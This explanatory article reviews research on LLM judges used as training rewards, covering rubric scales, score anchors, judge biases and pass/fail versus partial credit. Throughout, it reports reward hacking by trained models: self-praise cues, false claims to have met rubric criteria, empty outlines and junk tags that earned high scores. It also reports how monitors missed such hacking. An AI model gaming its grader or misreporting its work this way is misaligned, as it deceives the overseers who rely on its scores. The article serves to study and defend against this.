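The odds ratio measures whether a cue was associated with good or poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. Answers count as good if they scored above 0.5 without the bonus.

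odds ratio = odds that a good answer has the cue / odds that a poor answer has it

For example, if 5% of good answers and 9% of poor ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be (0.05/0.95) / (0.09/0.91), or about 0.53. A ratio above 1 means the cue was more common in good answers.

Within each task, runs with a higher ratio had an earlier onset, probably because ordinary learning makes the cues found in good answers more common, which gives the model more chances to earn the bonus. But there were only six runs, and the two highest ratios were only just above 1. The clearest contrast is between self-praise and the roughly neutral cues.

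The ratio doesn't measure how rare a cue is. Wang and colleagues think the model never learned the warm tone on VerInstruct or the rigid layout on HealthBench because it hardly ever produced them there. That would fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that a model first exploits junk answers that are common and that the judge accepts.

A larger bonus also led to earlier hacking. For the word cue on HealthBench, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0. GRPO's rescaling didn't cancel out the size of the bonus because the answers' original scores also differed.

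A cue that a model finds early does not necessarily spread quickly. Self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear and then spread quickly. The rigid layout appeared earlier but spread slowly. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. The "feel free" closing went from 20% to 60% in fewer than 30 steps.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each cue is to write. When they asked the untrained model for each cue directly, it produced the right words every time, the tone 99% of the time, self-praise 95% and the layout only 66%. The explanation is plausible but rests on a single slow run.

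A short trial run can therefore miss hacking. A developer who stopped either self-praise run at step 400 would have seen little sign of it. Checking samples from a single step can also miss it, because a polite closing seems harmless on its own. A monitor that read samples from each step separately flagged none of the three hacked HealthBench runs. An AI agent that compared early answers with late ones detected the hacking in all six hacked runs.

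### Changing the instructions and training the model

The studies by Lin and by Wang and colleagues make it reasonable to infer that vague instructions make a judge easier to game, but neither tested this. Lin changed the rubric without training a model. Wang and colleagues trained models but kept the rubric the same, and rewriting it could not have removed the bonus in their study because a separate judge awarded it.

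Testing whether vague instructions let in more surface cues would mean training the same model under vague and detailed instructions and counting the cues in each case. *ActReview* (2026) does part of this. To isolate the effect of the rubric, it trains models to write peer reviews with rewards from a generic judge, a fixed rubric or a rubric written for each case. Better reviews alone wouldn't show how much gaming had occurred, so the cues would need a separate count. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trains under different versions of a rubric, but it varies how the criteria combine instead of how vague they are.

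Experiments that keep the rubric fixed and change the judge show how much the judge's own standard matters. In *Judging the Judges* (not the paper of the same name on length bias), Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, using several judges with the same rubrics and rating prompt. Before training, 4.2% of the model's answers reached 4,000 characters. After training, 97.0% did with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the judge, but only 16.3% did with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

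One of these judges, GPT-4o-mini, showed a length bias of only 0.010 on MT-Bench, but training against it raised the average answer from 1,610 characters to 3,869. The tasks differed from those in MT-Bench, and a longer medical answer may meet more criteria. But when the researchers added a penalty for length, the answers averaged 1,815 characters and scored slightly higher on HealthBench, 0.314 against 0.296. The test cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, which may have lowered the scores of the longer ones. Even so, most of the extra text seems to have been unnecessary, and training against a judge can make answers longer even when its length bias looks negligible on ordinary answers.

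A different team from CHERRL's, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), did change the judge's instructions in *OPD Before RL*, but only after training. They taught a small model to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric, then trained the small model on science questions with a rubric judge. Although nobody had added a bonus for self-praise, by step 600 a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the answers as ones in which the model claimed to be correct or to have satisfied the rubric. On one task that asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model said it had provided the derivation when it hadn't, and got full marks.

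The original instructions told the judge to mark a criterion as met if the answer met it, but did not specify what counted as evidence. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, this time telling it to ignore such claims and quote supporting text. The average for all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404, which means the flagged answers lost about 0.57 each on average. The criteria and their weights stayed the same, so the loss of more than half the credit came from adding a few sentences about evidence.

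The researchers regraded only flagged answers, so the result doesn't show how often the stricter instructions would deny credit to good ones, or what the model would have learned if the stricter judge had trained it. It might have found another cue. In a second run, the researchers no longer told the larger model to maximise its score when it wrote the examples. The small model then learned to write outlines, such as an instruction to provide a numerical example without giving one, and the judge gave some of these full marks too.

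Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, came closer to a direct test. They taught small judges to copy the scores of gpt-oss-120b, then used those judges to train other models. They also gave rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b to some judges that scored without reasoning first. Models trained with these judges still did poorly when gpt-oss-120b graded them, so a more detailed rubric did not make up for a weak judge. But the ordinary prompt already contained rules about accuracy, helpfulness and following instructions, so the experiment compared a general rubric with a more detailed one. A judge told only to rate quality might have done worse than judges given either rubric.

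## Number scales and the descriptions of their levels

A judge prompt can list many qualities to assess without defining the scores on its scale. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) includes a judge prompt that was used as a training reward. The prompt requires a whole number from 1 to 10 and lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and how well the answer meets the user's constraints. It doesn't describe any of the ten scores or explain how a 7 differs from an 8, so two judges could agree about every quality of an answer and still score it differently.

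A one-point difference in score can have a large effect on training. If a judge gives seven of eight replies an 8 and the other a 9, GRPO gives the higher-scoring reply an advantage of about +2.6, regardless of why it received the extra point.

### A scale with and without score anchors

The shop with the cracked kettle could write, "Rate how well the reply resolves the complaint, from 1 to 5." With score anchors, the same scale might look like this:

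| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | Grants the refund, says when the money will arrive and explains what to do with the broken kettle |
| 4 | Grants the refund and gives a date, but doesn't mention the broken kettle |
| 3 | Grants the refund without giving a date |
| 2 | Apologises or asks for details, but leaves the refund undecided |
| 1 | Refuses the refund, or offers something the policy doesn't allow |

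A judge deciding between 3 and 4 with the one-line version might choose 4 because the reply is long or warm. The anchors make that choice depend on whether the reply gives a date. They can still be ambiguous, since a reply that grants the full refund and adds a voucher the policy forbids fits both 5 and 1.

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) measured how much this kind of guidance helps. They used BiGGen Bench, a set of open-ended tasks with handwritten criteria and a description for each score from 1 to 5. Two judges scored the answers with and without parts of the guidance. The table shows how closely their scores correlated with human scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

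| Guidance | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria, levels and a reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria and levels only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

In Lin's exam experiment, removing the criteria and levels changed almost nothing as long as the judges had the official answer. The loss here is larger, probably because an open-ended task has many good answers and a single reference covers only one of them. Lin also compared judges with each other instead of with people, which can miss a loss of accuracy. GPT-4o's scores were equally consistent across five runs with and without the criteria (0.908 and 0.909, where 1 is perfect), even though they were less accurate without them.

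Describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five, and would save some difficult writing. The developers of the Salamandra language models described every level of their rubrics. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), five levels were too fine for even expert humans to apply accurately on some criteria, so the developers switched to two levels for some rubrics. In tests on chat replies in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, judges separated answers slightly better with five levels than with three, but seven brought no consistent further gain.

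The descriptions of the middle scores might matter more in training than these results suggest. A benchmark contains very good and very bad answers, and a judge can do well by telling those apart. In training, a judge might score eight replies from one model to the same prompt, and all eight may belong between 3 and 4.

Judges also tend to give scores near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges score each answer ten times on 1–5 and 1–10 scales, with some randomness in their output. At least one score in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that answer. On the 1–10 scale, answers that people preferred often scored above 8, and the answers they rejected scored only slightly lower. Ties were common, and on the 1–5 scale Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs.

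Averaging several scores breaks some of these ties, because a judge that sometimes gives a 4 and sometimes a 5 will average near 4.5. Yamauchi and colleagues found that the average of five sampled GPT-4o scores had a correlation of 0.666 with human scores, compared with 0.635 for a single score at the model's most deterministic setting.

### Comparing 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a scale's range affects how well models agree with people. They took 25 items from each of six benchmarks, which covered sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, summaries, truthfulness and open-ended chat. Twelve graduate students and six models scored all 150 items on each of three scales with different ranges. Fractional scores were allowed, so the experiment tested the effect of a scale's range, not its number of levels.

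For each item, the researchers averaged the twelve human scores and the six model scores separately. They then compared the two sets of averages with an intraclass correlation, the same kind of measure Lin used, which counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement. For example, if people score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and models score them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the intraclass correlation is 0.77.

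| Scale | Among people | Among models | People and models | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The last column is the average distance between the human and model scores, as a share of the scale. People and models agreed best on the 0–5 scale, almost as well on 0–100, and worst on 0–10.

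The weak result for 0–10 may come more from the human raters than from the models. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women barely changed. The models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales. With so few raters, a couple of people who used the 0–10 scale unusually could have caused much of the drop.

The best scale also depended on the task. Agreement on sentence similarity was highest on the 0–100 scale, at 0.928. Agreement on the MT-Bench chat questions, which are the closest to support mail, was highest on 0–10, but only 0.570. Each model's own scores were also less consistent across the three scales on MT-Bench, where their agreement averaged 0.740, compared with 0.949 for toxic language. A shop therefore has little reason to expect that moving from 0–10 to 0–5 would improve its judge.

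*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen ranges, including unusual ones such as 0.74 to 1.48. After all scores were converted to a 0–100 scale, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0–5 range. For the 0.74–1.48 range, the figure was 24.0%.

The judge seems to have kept to familiar round numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave a 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100, in 58.5% of cases. On the 0–5 scale, its most common score was the maximum, 5.

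The most effective remedy Kim and colleagues tried was a score anchor for the top level alone, which told the judge that a fully correct or excellent answer gets the maximum score. On mathematics questions scored from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, where answers are harder to check, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Listing the permitted scores helped less on both.

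### Reordering and relabelling the levels

Rewriting a rubric can also change its layout without changing any description. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, started with a rubric that described scores 1 to 5 in ascending order. They reversed or shuffled that order, or replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals. In a separate test, they added a reference answer labelled with a score. The table gives results on BiGGen Bench for two of their five judges.

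| Change | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: average shift | Qwen3-8B: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.29 | 46.2% | 0.53 |
| Levels in random order | 22.6% | 0.27 | 34.9% | 0.40 |
| Letters E to A | 18.2% | 0.21 | 30.5% | 0.35 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.19 | 33.0% | 0.38 |
| Reference answer with score 5 | 45.5% | 0.56 | 36.5% | 0.44 |

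The average shift is in points on the five-point scale, ignoring direction and including answers whose scores stayed the same.

These changes didn't necessarily make the scores worse. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.567 with the original layout and 0.563 to 0.595 with the four new ones. Li, Dou and colleagues suggest trying descending order or letters, but layouts that helped one judge sometimes hurt another, so a customer would have to test the layouts on the judge it plans to use.

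Unlike the other changes, a reference answer gives the judge new information. A reference answer with full marks produced some of the most accurate scores in the experiment. When the reference answer had a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give other answers a similar score. The researchers therefore recommend a reference answer with full marks.

In an ascending list, the last option is also the highest score, so it's hard to tell whether a judge that often picks it is generous or favours the end of the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated the two by scoring each answer under ten orders of the scale, so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, Gemma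 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. gpt-oss-20b favoured the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger gpt-oss-120b chose the positions almost equally often.

Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the measured preference by about a third. Averaging over different orders also improved agreement with human scores, mainly for strongly biased judges. Using three orders gave 70% of the improvement from using ten, and using five gave 87%. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8%, so most of the benefit came from varying the order.

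When one prompt asks for several scores, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. For Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval, moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points out of 5.

These effects can change which answer scores highest. When Xu and colleagues compared scores from the fixed order with averages over ten orders, the top answer was different for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of those changes could come from breaking ties for the top score, since a single order mostly gives whole numbers and averaging produces fractions.

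### Reversing the scale

Scores can change even when the prompt stays the same. Much of the same team that tested the thirteen ranges measured this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of reversed scales. They ran the original prompt twice to see how often each judge repeated its own score. They also reversed the scale, making 1 the best score and 5 the worst, then subtracted each score from 6 to convert it back. The table shows exact agreement on SummEval for three of the seven judges.

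| Judge | Original prompt twice | Original and reversed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 points |

Most of GPT-5.4's disagreement under the reversal also appeared in the repeated run, so it is less sensitive to the reversal than Gemma, although the two look almost equally sensitive without that comparison. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the drop exceeded 2 points in 30 of 35 cases. It reached 33 points for Gemma on MT-Bench, which used a ten-point scale.

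In the repeated run, about one in ten of GPT-4o-mini's scores changed even though the prompt stayed the same and the model was at its most deterministic setting, the one Li, Dou and colleagues used for their judges. Part of the apparent effect of letters or Roman numerals in the earlier table may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

On SummEval, most judges were steadier when checking a summary's facts against the source than when judging its coherence or relevance. The researchers suggest that a judge depends less on the numbers when it has something external to check, though the results for some of their other criteria don't fit that explanation.

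Averaging a normal score with a reversed one beat a single normal score in 17 of 21 tests against benchmark labels. Much of that benefit may come from having two scores. When the researchers compared the mixture with two normal scores and with two reversed ones, it didn't clearly beat both in any of 20 cases. For Gemma on one benchmark, the mixture was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than two normal scores but only 0.19 points more accurate than two reversed ones, which suggests that the reversed prompt worked better there.

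### When the judge sees an earlier score

The anchoring effect is the human tendency to let a number seen beforehand influence a later estimate, and is unrelated to score anchors. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for it in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* by having them score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the answer as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random, always below the pass mark of 4.

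Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw this information. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose average score fell by only 0.01 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of answers it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points.

The size of the earlier score didn't always matter. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it was told an earlier score, and a score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. The judge may have reacted to being told that the text had failed before. For a summary, the new score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier one. Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score removed that relationship, but its average was still 0.46 points lower than when it wasn't told the score, compared with 0.43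 points lower without that instruction. Asking it to reason step by step made the drop larger.

The warning worked better in a task that used categories instead of scores. GPT-4.1's accuracy in classifying marketing messages fell by 7.8 percentage points when it saw a wrong earlier label, and the warning removed that loss. The surest remedy is to leave earlier verdicts out of the judge's prompt.

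A training judge usually doesn't see earlier scores when it scores an answer. But the model being trained writes part of the judge's prompt, so it could add a score itself, for example by claiming that reviewers had already given the reply 5 out of 5. Kapetanovic and colleagues showed their judges only failing scores and changed the attempt number at the same time, so their results don't show whether a high earlier score would raise the judge's new score.

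### When an unstable scale can be exploited

Nearly all of these experiments kept the answers fixed while changing the rubric or prompt. They measured agreement (how closely a judge's scores match those of people or other judges) and stability (how little the scores change between runs or layouts), but neither measures exploitability. A model can exploit a shift in scores only if the shift belongs to the bias term in Wang and colleagues' sum and favours replies with a feature the model can produce.

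Suppose that listing the levels from 5 to 1 raises all eight kettle replies by 0.3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the rise cancels out. The drop would also cancel out if every excellent reply got 7.0 instead of 7.2. If the layout changed between last week and this week, comparing their average rewards would be misleading, but the model gains nothing from the shift.

Extra points that go to different replies at random are just noise.

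An exploitable bias in a judge can look like noise. Suppose a judge gives the kettle replies either a 7 or an 8. It gives an 8 to 40% of plain replies and to 60% of equally good replies that end with a friendly offer of more help. The friendly ending raises the average score by only 0.2 points, and any single reply may get either score on a second run. A stability test would show that the scores vary, but not that the ending raises them. To detect the bias, the shop would have to score many pairs of replies that differ only in the ending and compare the averages.

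A weak preference like this won't necessarily lead to hacking. The model that Egashira and colleagues trained, for example, did not learn a trigger that worked only half the time. But averaging repeated scores would remove much of the noise and leave the gap of 0.2, making the friendly ending a more reliable way to raise the score. Averaging scores across several orderings of the levels would help only if the preference changed with the order. A perfectly stable judge could be the easiest to exploit, because any feature it wrongly rewards would raise the score every time.

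Score anchors could reduce the preference itself by giving the judge a better basis for choosing between a 7 and an 8. For example, if an 8 requires a date for the refund, the friendly ending should matter less. None of the experiments on anchors tested this by training a model.

The arithmetic also suggests using one order of the levels for all eight replies to a prompt during training, because any score shift the replies share then cancels out. A new random order for each reply would turn that shift into noise within the group. Xu and colleagues did not train a model with either arrangement.

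Training against a five-point scale can go wrong. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on school mathematics using scores from a small judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B, which rated correctness from 1 to 5 and had the right answer in its prompt. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy on the test questions peaked early, and the trained model began adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags to its answers. The researchers didn't vary the scale, so it's unclear whether describing the five levels would have helped, or whether such a small judge would have followed the descriptions.

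## Pass/fail verdicts or partial credit

A developer who doesn't want to describe five or ten levels can cut the scale to two, "met" and "not met". Companies that sell reinforcement fine-tuning disagree about whether this is wise. OpenAI tells customers to produce "a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", because a score that rises gradually as answers improve makes it easier to find the changes that matter during training. Amazon's post of 30 April 2026, *Reinforcement fine-tuning with LLM-as-a-judge*, recommends Boolean scoring, a yes or no on each criterion, because it is more reliable and varies less than a scale from 1 to 10, according to the post.

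Amazon doesn't follow this advice consistently. In the same post's case study, it trained a model to comment on legal contracts, and the judge scored each comment from 1 to 5 on three qualities, using written descriptions of the score levels for at least the first. The trained model averaged 4.33 out of 5, the best of the models compared, but Amazon doesn't report a run with Boolean scoring or how much either kind of score varied. Another Amazon post from that month, *How to build effective reward functions with AWS Lambda for Amazon Nova*, recommends partial credit instead of pass or fail. A third, *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*, suggests that partly correct reasoning with a wrong final answer might earn 0.8, which would give a high score to a model that had learned to write plausible working.

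The two companies are also talking about slightly different things, since Amazon's yes or no applies to each criterion, while OpenAI's smooth score is the reward used in training. If the shop with the cracked kettle scored remedy, timing and tone as pass or fail, with its weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a reply could still get any of seven totals. But the total wouldn't show how close a reply came to meeting a criterion it failed.

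### Why partial credit helps training

Pass/fail scoring works badly when the model almost always fails. If each of eight replies has a 5% chance of passing, all eight fail in 66% of groups (0.95⁸), and those groups provide no training signal for GRPO because every advantage is zero. AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models* similarly warns that training works poorly when fewer than 5% of examples earn a reward.

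Partial credit can separate answers that would all fail. Say the shop's timing criterion requires a date for the refund. Seven replies don't mention timing, and one says the money is on its way. Under pass/fail scoring, all eight get 0. If a vague promise earns 0.5, that reply gets an advantage of about +2.6, and the model learns to say something about timing. Once some replies give a date, those score higher.

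After GRPO rescales the scores, a full mark in the same position would have earned no more. Half credit therefore has a weaker effect than full credit only when another reply in the group scores higher. If the model never gives a date, perhaps because it can't look one up, training will push it towards vague promises as strongly as it would have pushed it towards dates.

Customers can also address rare passes by choosing different prompts. AWS offers an option that predicts how often the model will pass each prompt and favours those nearest 50%. At a 50% pass rate, eight answers all get the same verdict less than 1% of the time. AWS suggests the option for datasets of more than 5,000 prompts, so a shop with 200 customer messages would probably benefit more from adding a middle grade.

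### Why fewer grades are easier to judge

A study of school science answers gives some support to Amazon's claim about consistency. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen 2.5 72B grade short answers that already had reference labels. The judge received the question, a reference answer and grading guidelines. It chose between two labels, correct and incorrect, in one version and among five in another.

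The researchers also ran the judge ten times on each answer and measured its accuracy when the runs agreed. The last two columns use their strictest threshold, which required all ten runs to give an answer the same label.

| Labels | Accuracy | Kappa | Answers with ten matching labels | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 76% | 0.51 | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five | 57% | 0.34 | 54% | 64.1% |

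Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Deng and colleagues call the two-label kappa of 0.51 strong, although many researchers would call it moderate.

Two of the five labels, "contradictory" and "irrelevant", describe different kinds of wrong answer, and neither is a higher grade than the other. Some of the lost accuracy must come from having to tell these kinds apart, which the judge wouldn't need to do on a partial-credit scale. But its most common mistake, confusing "correct" with "partially correct" in both directions, is also relevant to partial credit. The judge also often labelled irrelevant answers as partially correct, so the middle grade gave undeserved credit.

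Consistency didn't guarantee accuracy either. Even with two labels and ten matching runs, the judge was wrong about nearly one answer in five.

Calling pass/fail scores "less variable" can also be misleading. When a reply sits at the cutoff, a pass/fail judge may give it 0 on one run and 1 on the next. A three-grade scale has more cutoffs at which the grade can flip, but each flip usually moves the score by only 0.5.

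### What a single cutoff hides

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, argues mathematically for keeping a third grade. Cole models the judge as forming a hidden score for each criterion on a continuous scale. The answer passes if that score is above a cutoff and fails otherwise.

Now suppose that training changes the model's answers so that every hidden score moves towards or away from the cutoff in proportion to its distance:

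new score = cutoff + d × (old score − cutoff)

Here d is any positive number. Each score stays on the same side of the cutoff, so no verdict changes. Cole calls this a stretch even when d is less than 1, which squeezes the scores together.

For example, suppose the criterion "explains what to do with the broken kettle" has a pass cutoff of 0.8. A "partly met" grade, if the judge had one, would start at 0.4. The table shows four replies before and after a stretch with d = 0.5.

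| Reply | Hidden score | Pass/fail verdict | Three-grade verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 → 0.85 | pass → pass | met → met |
| B | 0.70 → 0.75 | fail → fail | partly met → partly met |
| C | 0.30 → 0.55 | fail → fail | not met → partly met |
| D | 0.10 → 0.45 | fail → fail | not met → partly met |

With pass/fail verdicts, the shop sees one pass in four both times. With three grades, it sees two replies move from "not met" to "partly met". Those replies may have improved, for instance by mentioning the broken kettle without saying where to send it. Or the model may have added a sentence that gets partial credit without making the reply better. The shop would have to read the replies to tell which happened, and with pass/fail verdicts it would see no change to prompt it to do so.

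Cole's main theorem assumes that hidden scores on all the criteria jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Under that assumption, two versions of a model produce the same pattern of pass/fail verdicts, including how often different criteria pass together, if and only if stretching one version's scores around each criterion's cutoff gives the other's. The stretch factor, d, can differ between criteria. If a criterion has three or more grades with fixed cutoffs, its d must be 1, because any stretch would change the pattern of grades.

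A single pass rate can't determine both the average and the spread of the scores. A pass rate of 16% means the average is one standard deviation below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.8, the average could be 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, or 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A second cutoff at 0.4 distinguishes these cases, because 68% of answers would be "partly met" in the first and only 34% in the second. Adding more pass/fail criteria doesn't help, since each has its own unknown spread. Ruling out a stretch doesn't require a fourth or fifth grade.

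A stretch can't be detected from pass/fail verdicts, whatever the distribution of scores. The guarantee that a third grade reveals it depends on the scores following a bell curve, because scores with some other distribution could change within a grade without crossing either cutoff. The cutoffs also have to stay fixed. On mathematics questions, Cole's estimates of them drifted by up to 0.236 during training, even after accounting for ordinary improvement. Sampling noise would explain only about 0.03.

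Pass/fail grading can also hide a change in a reply without rewarding it. A change that doesn't alter any verdict doesn't alter any pass/fail reward either, so training doesn't favor it. Adding the third grade, "partly met", reveals the change in replies C and D, but also rewards it if that grade is worth 0.5. Cole's theorem is mostly an argument for recording the middle grade. Whether to reward that grade depends on what a reply must do to get it.

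### The tests on real answers

Cole trained the small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO on competition problems from MATH and college-level science problems from SciBench. A larger Qwen model judged seven criteria, scoring each 0, 0.5 or 1. It gave 0.5 in about 17% of its verdicts overall, but in only 7% for one criterion.

After fitting the hidden-score model to early answers, Cole stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, for a total of 14 stretches across the two subjects. None changed the pass/fail verdicts, as the theorem requires, but all of them changed the mix of three-grade verdicts. With 1,024 answers, as many as one training step produced, a statistical test detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. This is a best case, because the test used the exact distributions with and without the stretch, which someone monitoring a real run would have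 to estimate.

These results confirm that the third grade has the effect the theorem implies in two plausible settings. Cole created the stretches, so the results don't show that training produces them.

Cole also needed a model of ordinary improvement to tell suspicious changes from real progress. In this model, scores on all the criteria rise together as one underlying quality improves, though some rise more than others. On MATH and SciBench, the model predicted later grades much better than a baseline that assumed no change. Its prediction error on MATH was 0.119, compared with 0.322 for the baseline. On HealthBench, where the judge used four criteria, the model did worse than the baseline, with an error of 0.142 compared with 0.106.

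Cole suspects that the medical tasks were so varied that training improved performance on each criterion separately. The same could easily happen with support mail, since a reply can become more polite without getting the refund right. The failure doesn't undermine the theorem about the third grade, which doesn't depend on a single underlying quality. But Cole ran the 14 stretch tests only on MATH and SciBench, so there is no evidence yet that a third grade reveals as much on open-ended advice.

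### A cue that raises every criterion

No scale, however fine, can distinguish real improvement from a surface cue that has the same effect on the judge. Suppose that when the shop's replies get better, the hidden scores typically rise by 0.10 for remedy, 0.06 for timing and 0.04 for tone. If a confident, polished style raises them by the same amounts without improving the replies, the scores will look the same as they would after real improvement. If the style raised only the tone score, the unusual pattern could reveal the problem.

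Cole used the MATH results to construct an extreme case in which two hypothetical models had predicted accuracies 18.25 percentage points apart but received the same reward and produced identical frequencies for all 2,187 possible combinations of grades. The match has to be precise. When Cole disturbed it slightly, the same kind of best-case test detected the difference 94% of the time.

Cole didn't find this happening naturally. In ten training runs, Cole deliberately rewarded presentation and penalised sound reasoning, and all ten produced patterns of grades that differed from ordinary improvement. Cole also ran four searches for a harmful change that matched ordinary improvement closely enough to escape notice. In one, giving some existing answers more weight than others raised the reward by 3.07 points and lowered accuracy by 4.40, which was less than the five-point loss Cole had set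 as the minimum for harm. Selecting answers for presentation alone raised accuracy by 5.66 points, so it wasn't an attack. Cole points out that these failures don't prove that a trained model could never find an invisible attack.

A near match could mislead a customer who only watches the average reward. Unlike a stretch, a cue that lifts every criterion raises the reward, so training favours it. Self-praise is an obvious candidate, because it can influence the verdict on any criterion. More grades won't solve this. Cole recommends checking the gains against something outside the judge, such as correct answers kept out of training, an independent judge or a person reading the replies. An unusual pattern of grades is a reason to make that check, but it could also come from real progress on one criterion.

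### How far three grades settle the argument

A scale with three grades, each with its own description, follows much of both companies' advice. Amazon warns about scales with ten levels, and a third grade adds only one more boundary to a yes-or-no verdict. The third grade also lets training reward some progress before the model can pass. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample judge with three grades: 1 for an exact match with the reference, 0.5 for an answer that is "somewhat similar in meaning", and 0 for anything else.

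That middle description is too loose for a training reward. Two heart drugs are somewhat similar in meaning, and so are a refund and a voucher. The shop could describe its timing grades more precisely:

| Score | Timing |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a date or a number of days for the refund |
| 0.5 | Says that the refund is on its way, but not when it will arrive |
| 0 | Says nothing about when or whether the money is coming |

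A judge can check each of these against the text, and a customer would rather have the middle reply than the bottom one. The remedy criterion is different because the reply either grants the refund that the policy promises or doesn't. A middle grade for "offers some compensation" would reward the model for withholding money. Under Cole's theorem, leaving one criterion as pass/fail hides stretches only on that criterion, so the shop doesn't have to use the same number of grades everywhere.

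The middle grade needs testing before training, because judges seem inclined to use it when they're unsure. Deng and colleagues replaced students' answers with claims of quality or instructions to mark the answer correct, and the judge rejected more than 90% of these attacks. In some of its remaining mistakes, it treated the claims as the student's comments and gave partial credit. A team could run the same kind of check with replies that sound relevant but contain nothing useful, and count how many get 0.5.

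The software around the judge can also give half marks by accident. Amazon advises that if a call to the judge fails, the reward function should return a neutral 0.5 so that training can continue. If every other reply to a hard prompt gets 0, that 0.5 is the best score in the group. Training would then reward a model for writing replies that make the judge time out or return unreadable output. OpenAI's rule of turning non-numeric output into 0 avoids this incentive but punishes a good reply if the judge fails for an unrelated reason. Dropping the affected reply from the group would avoid both problems, if the training service allows it.

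None of these sources trained the same model with pass/fail verdicts and with three grades, then compared how much undeserved credit it earned under each. The case for three grades therefore rests on how training uses scores and on how judges grade fixed answers. A cautious team can have the judge give all three grades and log them, but count "partly met" as 0 in the reward for any criterion where partial credit proves easy to fake. The team can then still see replies clustering at "partly met", but those grades won't help training on prompts where no reply passes.

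## One overall score or a list of criteria

The shop can give a full or half mark for timing only if its rubric lists timing separately. It could instead ask the judge for one score for the whole reply. Training experiments that compare the two approaches mostly favour a list, though in one of them the best model came from a judge that read a list and gave a single score.

### What separate verdicts add

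Suppose one reply gives a date for the refund and another doesn't. A judge that compares the replies as a whole weighs that difference against all the others. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) expresses this as a sum:

overall gap = α × gap in timing + gap in everything else

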